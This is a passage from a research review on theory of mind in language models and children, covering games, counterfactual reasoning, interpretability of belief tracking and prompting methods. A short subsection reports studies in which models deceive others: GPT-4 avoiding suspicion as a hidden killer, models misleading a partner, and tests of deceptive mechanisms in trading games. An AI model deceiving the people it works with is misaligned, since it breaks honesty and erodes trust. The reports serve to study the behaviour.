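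In the second game, four players repeatedly decided how much to put into a shared pot. Larger models matched the others' contributions more closely. Teo treats this as a sign of deeper reasoning, but a player might also match contributions out of fairness. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed flat or rose, which is better evidence of fixed play. The models also generally didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when told which round was last. Teo notes that other researchers have found last-round cuts in more capable models, so this may be a limit of small models.

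Larger models didn't reliably do better in a game against opponents that adapt. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), models played hide-and-seek with two hiding places against algorithms that reason about their opponents to a known depth. As the seeker against one such algorithm, the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 lost 4.9 points per match and the 72B version lost 13.0.

### Playing better without knowing more

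Hide-and-seek with two places also shows how a model can win without accurately estimating what its opponent will do. A seeker that thinks there is a 51% chance the opponent is on the left makes the same move as one that is 99% sure. After training on good moves, Qwen 2.5 7B went from losing 13.5 points per match as the seeker to winning 2.3. A related version also played better after training, but its forecasts of the opponent's moves were still less accurate than always saying 50%.

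Xie and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 what its opponent expected it to do. Its answers were again less accurate than always saying 50%. In a separate set of 54 decisions, it chose the better move 36 times using its own estimate of the opponent's expectation, and 52 times when the researchers gave it the true one. So GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one. Using the belief may have required only a simple rule, such as hiding wherever the opponent doesn't expect it.

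Telling a model what others believe doesn't always lead it to act accordingly. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a language model received the characters' beliefs in a simulation but still often chose actions that didn't fit them.

### Training on what the opponent expects

He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to infer expectations during play. Before each move, the model writes down four things:

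1. What the opponent was trying to do last turn.
2. What the opponent expects the model to do now.
3. What the model itself is trying to do.
4. What the opponent will do next.

The opponent writes the same four things, so the training system can check the first two answers against what the opponent wrote, and the fourth against the opponent's next move. A language model scores each match from 0 to 1. The system averages the three scores, compares the average with the averages from other attempts at the same turn, and combines the result with the reward for how the game went.

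The table gives normalized scores. Where an entry has two scores, the first is for moving first and the second is for moving second. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, weaker opponent | 65.2 / 69.6 | 90.8 / 81.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.7 / 70.2 | 94.0 / 90.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 58.5 | 80.2 |
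| *Games not used in training* | | |
| Connect Four, weaker opponent | 63.2 / 57.0 | 70.4 / 70.3 |
| Leduc poker | 61.4 / 56.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| Simple Hanabi | 55.5 | 68.6 |

Part of the gain probably comes from practice at games in general. MARSHAL, a model of the same size that learned by playing against itself, scored 77.1 on Mini Hanabi, close to Strat-Reasoner's 80.2, but was much further behind at Kuhn poker. When He and colleagues removed the reasoning scores from training on Mini Hanabi, the model did no better than the baselines, so the scores seem to matter. But we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the second item, the only one about the opponent's expectations, because the system averages it with the others.

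### Coordination and help

Deeper reasoning doesn't always make an agent a better partner. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two agents chose between A and B for 15 rounds, and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. They started from a clash, meaning that both had made the same choice. After a clash, a level-0 agent switches, while a level-1 agent stays put because it expects its partner to switch. When a level-0 agent was paired with a level-1 agent, each earned the maximum of 75 points. Two level-1 agents both stayed put every time and earned nothing.

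In general, pairs did best when their levels differed by exactly one. Mu and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates its partner's level from past moves and adjusts to it. It earned 70 to 75 points with partners at levels 0, 1 and 2. When one version was paired with a copy of itself, the pair earned nothing because both kept adjusting at the same time. A version that made some of its choices at random averaged 68 points with a copy of itself.

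Help often means giving someone a true belief, as when an assistant tells Carla about the new room. Slater and colleagues found that both models and people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety. It is less reassuring for GPT-5, which had a much smaller gap and was the only model to outperform the human participants. The models were also following instructions, so the test does not measure what they would choose to do.

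### Exploitation and deception

An agent can exploit a simple opponent without reasoning deeply. After reinforcement learning, one of the hide-and-seek models won 38.3 out of 50 points as the seeker against an opponent that repeats a move after winning and changes it after losing. The same model won only 1.0 points against an algorithm that models its opponent's learning, and lost 8.6 points to GPT-5.4. Such an agent could do well against people with predictable habits even if it is poor at working out what others believe.

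Deception seems to depend more directly on beliefs, since the deceiver aims to make someone believe something false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with Hoodwinked, a game in which a secret killer must avoid suspicion. Killers controlled by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than those controlled by smaller models.

Small models can fail at both helping and deceiving. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether 11 models that process images and text, none larger than 15 billion parameters, could guide a partner to a reward or lead the partner away from it. Most couldn't signal consistently through movement and gaze. A system with a built-in module for modelling the partner's beliefs succeeded at both tasks, so the same module can be used to help or to deceive.

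Successful deception doesn't prove that a model was reasoning about its victim's beliefs. A better test is to change what the victim knows and see whether the model's behavior changes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran this test on two families of open-weight models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. In some cases, the model's preference for deceiving the other party depended on what that party knew. In others, the model's behavior looked deceptive but the proposed mechanism was absent.

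## Is reasoning about beliefs a separate ability, or part of a more general one?

Just after Ben's email, Ana thinks that Carla expects Room 1. One way to work this out is to ask where Carla would expect the meeting to be if Ben had emailed only Ana, which is a counterfactual question that doesn't mention Ana's beliefs. Ana believes that Ben did email only her, so the answer is also where she thinks Carla expects the meeting to be. If people and models reason about beliefs this way, theory of mind partly relies on the more general skill of counterfactual reasoning. If they have a separate system for thinking about minds, they could be good at questions about beliefs and bad at counterfactual ones, or the reverse.

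### Do children need counterfactuals to understand beliefs?

Riggs and colleagues (1998), in *Are Errors in False Belief Tasks Symptomatic of a Broader Difficulty with Counterfactuality?*, proposed that young children fail false-belief tasks because they can't yet reason from a premise they know to be untrue. In a typical story, Max puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His mother uses some of it to bake a cake and puts the rest in a cupboard. A child then answers two questions:

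- Where will Max look for his chocolate?
- If his mother had not baked a cake, where would the chocolate be?

The answer to both questions is the drawer, but the second doesn't require understanding belief. Three- and four-year-olds who got one right tended to get the other right too, regardless of age and language skills.

In 1999 Donald Peterson and Kevin Riggs explained this by comparing what a child knows to a database of events. To work out what Max thinks, the child temporarily ignores the events Max missed and then asks where the chocolate is. The counterfactual question works the same way, except that the child is told which event to ignore and doesn't have to attribute the answer to anyone. This could explain why children usually find the counterfactual question easier. Rafetseder and Perner found that pattern in *Belief and Counterfactuality* (2018) when they compared 18 correlations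 from 10 papers.

There is also evidence that counterfactual reasoning and reasoning about false beliefs are not the same ability. In *Counterfactual conditionals and false belief*, Perner, Sprung and Steinkogler (2004) told children stories about journeys. When each starting point led to only one destination, children of three and a half answered 75% of the counterfactual questions correctly. They reached that level a year later when every starting point connected to every destination, and a year and a half later on false-belief questions about either kind of journey. So children can reason from an untrue premise well before they can reliably say what a mistaken person thinks.

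Counterfactual reasoning could still be necessary for understanding false beliefs without being sufficient. Research described in *Imaginative Thought* (2026) fits this idea. Six-year-olds answered a counterfactual question and a false-belief question, both about a character's reasons for acting. About a third got both right, about a third got both wrong, and nearly all the rest got only the counterfactual question right. Autistic children developed both skills somewhat later but showed a similar pattern.

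### Two ways to answer "what if?"

Some counterfactual questions stay hard for children for much longer. Suppose Marie gets soaked by rain on her way to a swimming pool and then jumps in. If it hadn't rained, she would still be wet, because she would still have jumped in. *Basic Conditional Reasoning* (Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner, 2014) reports that five-year-olds give this answer about 18% of the time. Ten-year-olds get about half of such questions right, and twelve-year-olds 88%.

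Younger children seem to think about what usually happens when it doesn't rain, and to forget that Marie went swimming. Leahy and colleagues call this basic conditional reasoning. Mature counterfactual reasoning keeps all the facts that don't depend on the change, as Lewis's closest worlds do. The two methods usually give the same answer, so a child can pass many counterfactual tests without mature counterfactual reasoning.

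This gives a stricter test of the link with beliefs. If children use counterfactual reasoning to work out what someone believes, those who make the basic mistake about rain and pools should also make it about beliefs. Rafetseder and Perner tested this with 65 children aged about three to seven. In their story, Ben leaves blue footprints on a floor and goes outside. Sarah then leaves red ones, which Ben doesn't see. The children chose from four pictures to show what Ben thinks the floor looks like, and what it would look like if Sarah had not walked on it. The correct answer to both questions is "blue footprints". The basic mistake is to answer "no footprints", even though Ben made the blue ones.

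The children averaged 1.04 out of 2 on the belief questions and 1.10 on the counterfactuals. In an easier version, where Ben wiped up his own footprints first, they averaged 1.33 and 1.63. In the harder version, scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.51 after controlling for age. The children rarely answered by describing the real floor, so the results don't support another common explanation, that both questions are hard because children can't ignore what they know to be true.

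Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*, found the same link in older children. In one story, a mother leaves sweets on a high shelf that her tall son can reach but her small daughter can't. The son takes them to his room, ducking so that his mother, who only glimpses him, thinks he is his sister. Participants were asked where the mother thinks the sweets are. The correct answer is on the shelf, because the daughter couldn't have reached them. Children of seven and eight averaged only 0.40 out of 2 on these false-belief questions, and 0.85 on matching counterfactual questions about where the sweets would be if the daughter had come instead. Their usual mistake on both was to say that the sweets were in the girl's room. Adults averaged 1.70 on the false-belief questions and 1.80 on the counterfactual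 ones. Scores on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.56 across all 80 participants, and 0.73 in a second experiment with simpler stories and 85 children.

The researchers conclude that belief reasoning and counterfactual reasoning draw on similar processes. They favor a "teleological" theory, also described in *The practical other* (2018), in which we expect people to believe and do what they have good reason to. In reality, Max has no good reason to look in the drawer, because his chocolate is no longer there. He would have one if it were, so we use that counterfactual to make sense of what he does.

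The sweets story supports a narrower conclusion, that noticing someone's mistake may be a different skill from working out what else they would conclude from it. All 80 participants correctly said that the mother thought her daughter had been in the kitchen, so the children who went wrong did so when working out what else the mother would conclude. Both test questions require that step, but Max's story hardly does. Rafetseder and Perner's results also support the distinction. Children's predictions in a classic false-belief task correlated at 0.45 with their answers about Ben's beliefs in the easy version, but at only 0.13 in the harder one. Social counterfactuals require both skills. For example, Ana's mistake about the email matters only because of what it leads her to conclude about Carla.

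### Photographs and brain scans

Researchers can test whether reasoning about beliefs is a separate ability by comparing it with reasoning about other things that go out of date. In the false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik published in 1990, someone photographs an object and then someone else moves it. The child has to say where the object is in the photograph. As with Max, the right answer is the old place, but no one has a false belief.

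*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) summarizes brain-imaging studies that compare false beliefs with outdated photographs, maps or signs. The right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, responds much more to false beliefs, even when the content is the same. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence of a system specialized for thinking about minds, though some dispute it. The region's activity also reflects the content of someone's mental representation, but not whether it is true, so the region doesn't seem to be a general detector of mistakes.

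A photograph is an imperfect comparison because it correctly shows where the object was, whereas Max is wrong about where his chocolate is now. Maps and signs are closer to beliefs, since people use them to find out how things are now. Rafetseder and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which counterfactual and false-belief questions activated largely overlapping brain regions. Both findings can be right, because a task can use both a specialized region and general-purpose ones.

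Even a specialized system for reasoning about beliefs would need general knowledge. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a self-contained system could do this reasoning, since any fact might turn out to be relevant to what someone thinks. Chandra and colleagues answer him with the example of SQL, a language for searching databases. SQL has no built-in knowledge of apartments, but it can find the cheapest one near a station if someone supplies the data. Similarly, a system for reasoning about minds could contain rules about how people form beliefs, while other parts of the mind supply facts, such as that small girls can't reach high shelves. Children's mistakes about the sweets might then come from the information supplied to the system rather than from the system itself. This makes it hard to use correlations in test scores to choose between the theories.

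### Swapping parts of a model between prompts

With language models, researchers can change the internal computations directly. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that Sahin and colleagues studied, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 in total.

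They looked for heads that track whether a belief is out of date. Suppose the model reads two stories about a food truck:

- **Alice misses the move.** The truck is on Elm Avenue. After Alice drives away, its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would look on Elm Avenue.
- **Alice sees the move.** The truck is on Juniper Lane, and Alice watches its owner move it to Elm Avenue. Alice would again look on Elm Avenue.

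The researchers recorded a head's output at the end of one prompt and substituted it for the same head's output in the other. If a head encodes that Alice's information is out of date, moving its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started in the second story. Because the answer to both prompts is Elm Avenue, this shift would show that the head carries more than the answer. The researchers identified the heads that do carry the answer by using other pairs of prompts, in which the right answer differed but Alice's information was equally up to date.

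The researchers did this for every head and found two groups. "Divergence heads", mostly in layers 29 to 35, signal whether the belief still matches the world. "Answer heads", mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieve the place. When both things changed at once, adding each head's two separate effects closely predicted its combined effect (correlation 0.98). Google's Gemma-2-27B showed a similar pattern.

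Sahin and colleagues then repeated the experiment without beliefs.

| Version | Keeps the old information | Has the new information |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice sees the truck move |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs the truck after it moves |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a` changes | `b = a`, then `a` changes |

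In Python, the first command makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes. The second only gives the same list another name, so `b` changes along with `a`.

Mostly the same divergence heads mattered in the belief, photograph and code versions. The correlation between heads' effects was 0.87 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. Beliefs were thus closer to code than to photographs, which would be unexpected if these heads were specialized for reasoning about minds.

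The signals also carried over between tasks, though unevenly. The researchers measured how the heads' outputs differed between outdated and current photographs, then added this difference, the photograph signal, to the same heads while the model answered belief questions. It pushed the model towards the other place slightly more than the belief signal did. When used on the other tasks, the belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions, but only 36% of the code signal's effect on code questions. So the three tasks share something, but each also seems to have something of its own.

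These results are good evidence that the model hasn't only memorized false-belief stories, because a memorized story about Alice wouldn't help with Python. They are weaker evidence that nothing in the model is specialized for beliefs. The researchers swapped outputs only at the last token, after the model had read the story. By then it may have worked out that Alice missed the move. That takes some understanding of what people can see, while working out that a photograph is old takes only the order of events. The shared heads could be a common last step after different kinds of reasoning. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that belief-specific parts may exist elsewhere.

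People may use a similar first step. *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* (2023) discusses the possibility that we attribute a belief to someone only when we notice that their view differs from ours. Otherwise, we might treat our own view as shared. If so, reasoning about minds would begin with a general ability to notice differences, even if a specialized system takes over afterwards.

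### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model finds the answer to a simple question about belief. In one of their stories, the first character fills a container with beer and the second fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the containers are opaque. What does the second character think the second container holds? Llama-3-70B finds the answer in four steps:

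1. As it reads, it tags each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags of the second character and second container together with the tag for the second drink.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the tags of the character and container in the question to the last token. An attention step finds the earlier word stored with matching tags and brings back the tag "second drink".
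4. Another attention step uses that tag to find the second drink and brings back the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In a lookback, the model keeps a short label marking where information is stored and retrieves that information only when needed.

An experiment with a second story shows that the model carries a label. In this story, the character in the question comes first, the drinks are new, and the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the last token's numbers from this story into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by then. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The model would give this answer if the copied numbers meant "first drink".

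If the story says that one character can see the other's actions, the model adds another lookback. It tags the sentence that says so, and later uses the tag to retrieve information about the character being watched. When asked what the watcher believes is in the other container, the model then names a drink instead of answering "unknown". Because the story has only two characters, the researchers couldn't tell exactly what information the model retrieves.

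Most of this is not specific to minds, since a model could use the same tags to track who owns which car. The lookback for who can see whom is the best candidate for something specific to beliefs, but these stories state what each character can see. In real life, and in the moved meeting, working out what each person can see is often the hard part.

Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms work together: the divergence heads determine whether to use the old or new information, and a lookback retrieves it. Earlier work, summarized by Prakash and colleagues, showed that simple classifiers can read different characters' beliefs from a model's internal numbers. Changing those numbers also changes how well the model does on theory-of-mind tests. So models represent beliefs in some form, and the newer studies begin to explain how models retrieve those beliefs.

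### What happens with nested beliefs

Both of those studies cover only first-order beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* looked inside Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B as they answered HopToM's nested questions. The researchers stopped the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time, and measured in nats how much less likely the model's original answer became. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

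| Paragraph hidden | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| *When the model was right* | | |
| The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| One that settles a shorter prefix | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *When it gave the answer for a shorter prefix* | | |
| The one that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| The one that settles that shorter prefix | 12.6 | 11.2 |

One question about the burst-pipe story is where Ben thinks Ana thinks Carla thinks the meeting is. A model that correctly answers "Room 1" would be relying on the paragraph about the original arrangement. If it answers "Room 2", it would be hardly using that paragraph and relying instead on the one about Ben's email, which is evidence for what Ben thinks Ana believes.

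When the models were right, they barely needed to attend to the paragraphs about the intermediate beliefs while processing the question and answer. They might go straight to the deciding event instead of working through one believer at a time. But the rest of the story could still attend to those paragraphs, so the models may already have used them while reading it to help choose the right event.

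The same method shows that answer options change how these two models reach their answers. With seven options, hiding the deciding paragraph lowered the correct answer's score by 9.0 nats for Gemma and 4.0 for Qwen, much less than without options. On fifth-order questions, Qwen's drop was only about 1 nat, which suggests it often found the answer by eliminating the others.

These experiments don't show whether picking the wrong paragraph is a general problem with looking things up or a specific problem with reasoning about minds. The three studies examined the internals only of open-weight models with 14 billion to 405 billion parameters, which answered without extended reasoning. We don't know whether the strongest current models work the same way, especially in reasoning mode.

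### Is passing the tests enough?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that models can pass theory-of-mind tests without having a theory of mind, which they see as a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They tested GPT-4o for three features they think any theory of mind should have, even if it differs from the human one.

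**Coherence** means that the model systematically combines beliefs, desires and costs to predict actions. In the test, Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has beliefs about what is inside. GPT-4o had to predict which he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents. It passed because its predictions agreed best with a set of rules based on how people reason. The test was fairly easy, since "box" is the right answer 85% of the time, but GPT-4o did better than it would have by always answering "box".

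**Abstractness** means that the same model of minds works in different settings. The researchers replaced the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with two genres, action and romance. Every situation in one setting had a match in the other. They checked how well GPT-4o's answers in the first setting predicted its answers in the second.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings |
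|---|---|
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes and wants | 0.39 |
| What the character wants | 0.18 |

**Consistency** means that the model's explanations of actions fit its predictions. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and the model infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box contains only apples. If we then tell the model that he has this belief and this dislike, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. GPT-4o fell short on this test in both settings. It also failed a stricter version based on Bayes' rule.

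Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind. They expect other models to have the same problem, but they tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. Newer models might do better.

They also didn't give the tests to people, so we don't know how close to perfect a person would get. Other evidence suggests that people are not perfectly consistent. The participants in Rafetseder and colleagues' first experiment answered belief and counterfactual questions about two stories with the same structure, and only 49% gave the same type of answer to all four questions. Most participants were children, and the adults did much better. But Sahin and colleagues note that adults also sometimes fail altered versions of false-belief tasks. Requiring near-perfect agreement may therefore be too strict.

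The two settings are not quite equivalent either. Someone might walk 50 steps for an orange but not wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. This could explain some of the differences in predicted actions. It doesn't easily explain the correlation of 0.18 for desires, because choosing the option that takes more walking or waiting should suggest a strong preference in both settings.

One could also reply that a causal model of minds doesn't need dedicated parts. If a model tracks outdated information in the same way for beliefs, photographs and code, that part of its reasoning is already more abstract than Muchovej and colleagues require. On this view, the general parts only need to give consistent answers together. GPT-4o was most consistent across settings when reasoning about beliefs, the part for which Sahin and colleagues found a shared mechanism. This is suggestive, although they studied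 different models and didn't look for such a mechanism for desires.

The consistency test matters for counterfactuals however we define theory of mind. Pearl's method requires both an inference and a prediction. For example, we infer from Ana's note that she is considerate, then predict what she would do without the hidden copy. A model can do well at each step separately and still get the counterfactual wrong if its inferences don't fit its predictions.

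### What would settle the question for counterfactuals?

The simplest experiment would repeat Sahin and colleagues' swaps with the kind of counterfactual question that Riggs and colleagues asked children. After the food truck story, we could ask "If the owner had not moved the truck, where would it be?" The two abilities would share an important part if the divergence heads for beliefs also controlled this answer, and if switching those heads off damaged both belief and counterfactual answers but not answers about plain facts. If switching them off damaged only the belief answers, the two abilities would be at least partly separate.

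The experiment should include harder questions, like the one about Marie and the pool. A model can answer the food-truck counterfactual correctly by recalling the truck's old location, but with Marie it has to remove the rain and keep her jump into the pool. If the same heads mattered for the easy questions but not the hard ones, the shared part would be retrieving old information, not counterfactual reasoning in general.

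We could also test whether models struggle with higher-order questions because the questions are nested or because they are about minds. Suppose someone writes the meeting room on a whiteboard, a photographer takes a picture of the whiteboard, and both the room and the whiteboard later change. The question "Which room does the whiteboard in the photograph show?" is nested but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. If models failed to work through every level as often on questions like this as on matched questions about beliefs, the problem would be nesting in general.

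For children, a training study would be more informative than another correlational study. Researchers could teach one group to answer questions like the one about Marie, but only about objects and weather, and then ask where the mother thinks the sweets are. If the group did better than untrained children, that would show that counterfactual reasoning helps children work out what follows from a false belief. If they also got better at saying who the mother thought had been in the kitchen, that would show that it helps them notice false beliefs too. Testing this second effect would require younger children, since those of seven and over already answer that question correctly.

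None of these experiments would be enough for a question that combines the two abilities, such as "If Ben had copied Carla openly, where would Ana have thought that Carla expected the meeting to be?" The model has to separate the difference between the altered and real stories from the difference between Ana's view and the facts. Ana is wrong about Carla in the real story but right in the altered one. A single signal meaning "out of date" can't represent both differences, and a model that relied on one might carry Ana's mistake over into the altered story and answer "Room 1". To answer reliably, it would need signals tied to a particular person and a particular version of events. Sahin and colleagues suggest looking for signals tied to particular people, and the same search could include versions of the story.

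## Which methods make models better at it?

To answer a question about nested beliefs, a model has to identify who learned what, work out what one person thinks another believes, and use that to find the answer. Some methods only tell the model how to do this. Others do some of the steps for it, and in the most extreme case the model only reads the story and a program does the rest. Researchers have also trained models to do better without this help.

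### Building one view inside another

A simple way to stop a model from answering with the facts instead of a character's beliefs is to hide whatever the character doesn't know. SimToM, published by Alex Wilf and others in 2024, prompts the model twice, first to cut the story down to the events that the characters in the question could observe, and then to answer the question from what is left. TimeToM, published the same year by Guiyang Hou and others, numbers the events and lists each character's beliefs over time. To work out what Ana thinks Carla thinks, it finds the times when both could observe what was happening and uses only those times to determine what Carla believed.

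Both methods have trouble with the moved meeting. Ana and Carla both read Ben's email, so the filtering keeps it, and the model would conclude that Ana thinks Carla expects Room 2. The model needs to remove Carla's copy because Ana doesn't know Carla received it.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, address this with a method called RecToM, which builds Carla's view out of Ana's view instead of out of the story:

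1. Turn each sentence into an event and keep a running list of the facts, such as where things are and who is present.
2. List the believers in the question, starting with the outermost.
3. Go through the events as the first believer. Keep what that person could observe, drop the rest, and fill each gap by assuming that the person still believes what they believed before.
4. Treat the result as the story and repeat step 3 for the next believer.
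5. Ask a plain question of fact about the end of the final version.

Ana's version of the moved meeting includes Ben's email to her but no hidden copy. In it, Carla has heard nothing since the original arrangement, so Carla's version still has the meeting in Room 1, which is the right answer. The language model still has to decide who could observe what, since fixed rules handle only the running list of facts.

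With RecToM, four models scored between 98.5% and 100% on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, up from between 76% and 92% with chain-of-thought prompting. Removing the list of facts lowered scores by 4 to 11 points. Letting the model update the list itself lowered them by at most 1.5 points, so having the facts written down seems to matter more than what updates them. Scores were lower, at 86% to 98%, on FanToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave. Models sometimes answered as if a late arrival had heard the whole conversation.

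When *Beyond Belief Nesting* reran RecToM with Gemini 3 Flash, RecToM scored 67.5% on Hi-ToM instead of 98.5%. Conflicting official answers to 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions may explain part of the gap, because a method that always answers consistently can score at most 88.5% if both versions of each question count. On HopToM's certified questions, which have full effective order, RecToM and TimeToM both averaged about 55%, the same as chain-of-thought prompting. They did better than chain-of-thought on fourth- and fifth-order questions but worse on first-order ones. The researchers had to adapt the prompts and were comparing these methods with their own, so the rerun may understate how well RecToM and TimeToM can work.

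### Scoring the reasoning

Wu and colleagues' DEL-ToM lets a model reason in its own way and checks each step. To train the checker, they generated 20,000 examples with Hi-ToM's script and had GPT-4o-mini reason through them. A program used the product update to work out the right belief after each sentence of the story, and each reasoning step was labeled "correct" or "incorrect" accordingly. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the labels. For a new question, a model writes up to 1,024 separate lines of reasoning, the checker scores them, and DEL-ToM selects the answer with the highest total score.

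This raised Llama 3.2 3B's average on Hi-ToM stories from 47.4% to 81.0%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.1% to 84.5%. Taking the most common answer, without the checker, didn't help. Wu and colleagues think this is because social reasoning is too dynamic to settle by voting. A simpler explanation is that a model often repeats the same mistake across its answers, such as stopping early in the chain of believers, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

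The test stories came from the same generator as the training stories, and the scores use the best of four ways of combining the step scores. On hand-written first-order stories, Qwen3-4B gained only 5 points. The worked example in the prompt follows a rule that a private message can't change beliefs above second order. This is wrong for the moved meeting, where Ana's note changes what Carla thinks Ana thinks Carla thinks. A checker trained on such stories could mark the correct step as a mistake.

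### Letting a program find the answer

*Beyond Belief Nesting* introduces HopTrace, a method in which a model reads the story once and writes a list of records, and an ordinary program answers every question from the list. Each record contains a value, such as "Room 2", and identifies whose own belief changed to that value. It also lists, in groups, the people who have access to the information. People in the same group all know that they share it. An arrow from one group to another means that the first group knows about the second group's access, but not the reverse. Another symbol marks anyone who others wrongly think has the information.

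Here is one way to encode the moved meeting:

| Record | Room | Who has access | Whose own belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original arrangement | 1 | Ana, Ben and Carla | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| 2. Email to Ana | 2 | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| 3. Hidden copy | 2 | Ben and Carla → Ana and Ben | Carla |
| 4. Ana's note | 2 | Ana and Carla → Ben | Nobody |

For each prefix of the question, the program searches backwards for the latest record that settles it. If the prefix has one believer, the record must have changed that person's own belief. If it has more than one, the first believer must be in the record's first group, and each later believer must be in the same group as the previous believer or in the next group.

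Before the note, only the first three records exist. If we ask where Carla thinks Ana thinks Carla thinks the meeting is, the program does this:

- **Carla:** Record 3 is the latest to change Carla's own belief, so the room is Room 2.
- **Carla, Ana:** Record 3 has Carla in its first group and Ana in the next, so the room is Room 2.
- **Carla, Ana, Carla:** Record 3 doesn't count, because Carla isn't in Ana's group or in a later one. Record 2 leaves Carla out. Record 1 includes everyone, so the answer is Room 1.

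With record 4 added, the program gives all twenty-one beliefs in the "after the note" column of the first section's table. But a small encoding error can make its answers wrong. If the model left out the arrow to Ben in record 4, the program would output that Ana thinks Carla thinks Ben expects Room 1. The correct answer is Room 2, because Carla learned from the note that Ben had moved the meeting.

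The table shows average scores for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HopToM's certified narrative questions.

| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% | 55.2% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 54.9% |
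| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 76.6% |

HopTrace also helps in reasoning mode. At fourth order, the models averaged 83.2% with it and 60.5% without it. At fifth order, they averaged 85.8% with it and 57.9% without it.

HopTrace also used fewer tokens, about 4,200 per story to answer nine questions, while TimeToM used about 86,000 and RecToM about 165,000 to answer five. RecToM's total is about 33,000 tokens per question, five times what Lei and colleagues reported on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4, so the true difference may be smaller.

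To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured the loss over all 900 narrative questions:

- Replacing the groups and arrows with a plain list of people cost 23.5 points.
- Stepping back through each person's own beliefs, instead of searching separately for each prefix, cost 39.9 points.
- Having the language model follow the search rules, instead of the program, cost 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude lost little, but DeepSeek fell to 29.2% and Gemini to 34.4%.

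On 90 questions from the ten basic plots, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100% when the researchers replaced the models' records with correct ones, so all the remaining errors on these questions came from the encoding. The perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers used the same kind of records to design the questions. Still, the gap suggests that encoding is the place to look for improvement. It is also consistent with the test by Bawatneh and colleagues, in which models had trouble saying who believed what.

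HopTrace helps weaker models less. Across all 1,800 questions, it raised Gemma 4 31B from 33.2% to 67.7%, but Qwen3-32B only from 25.3% to 38.7%, because Qwen often failed to record that one person knew about another's access. HopTrace also isn't always the best method. On the certified narrative questions, Claude scored 76.8% with HopTrace and 89.2% with direct prompting that included answer options, though real conversations don't usually provide these.

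### Describing the whole social situation

HopTrace records only the information needed to answer its questions. Social world models describe more of the situation, including what people want, feel and do, and most also predict what happens next.

In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a format called S3AP. A language model that hasn't seen the question records the state of the surroundings and what each person observes, feels and does at each step of a story. Another model then gets both the story and the record.

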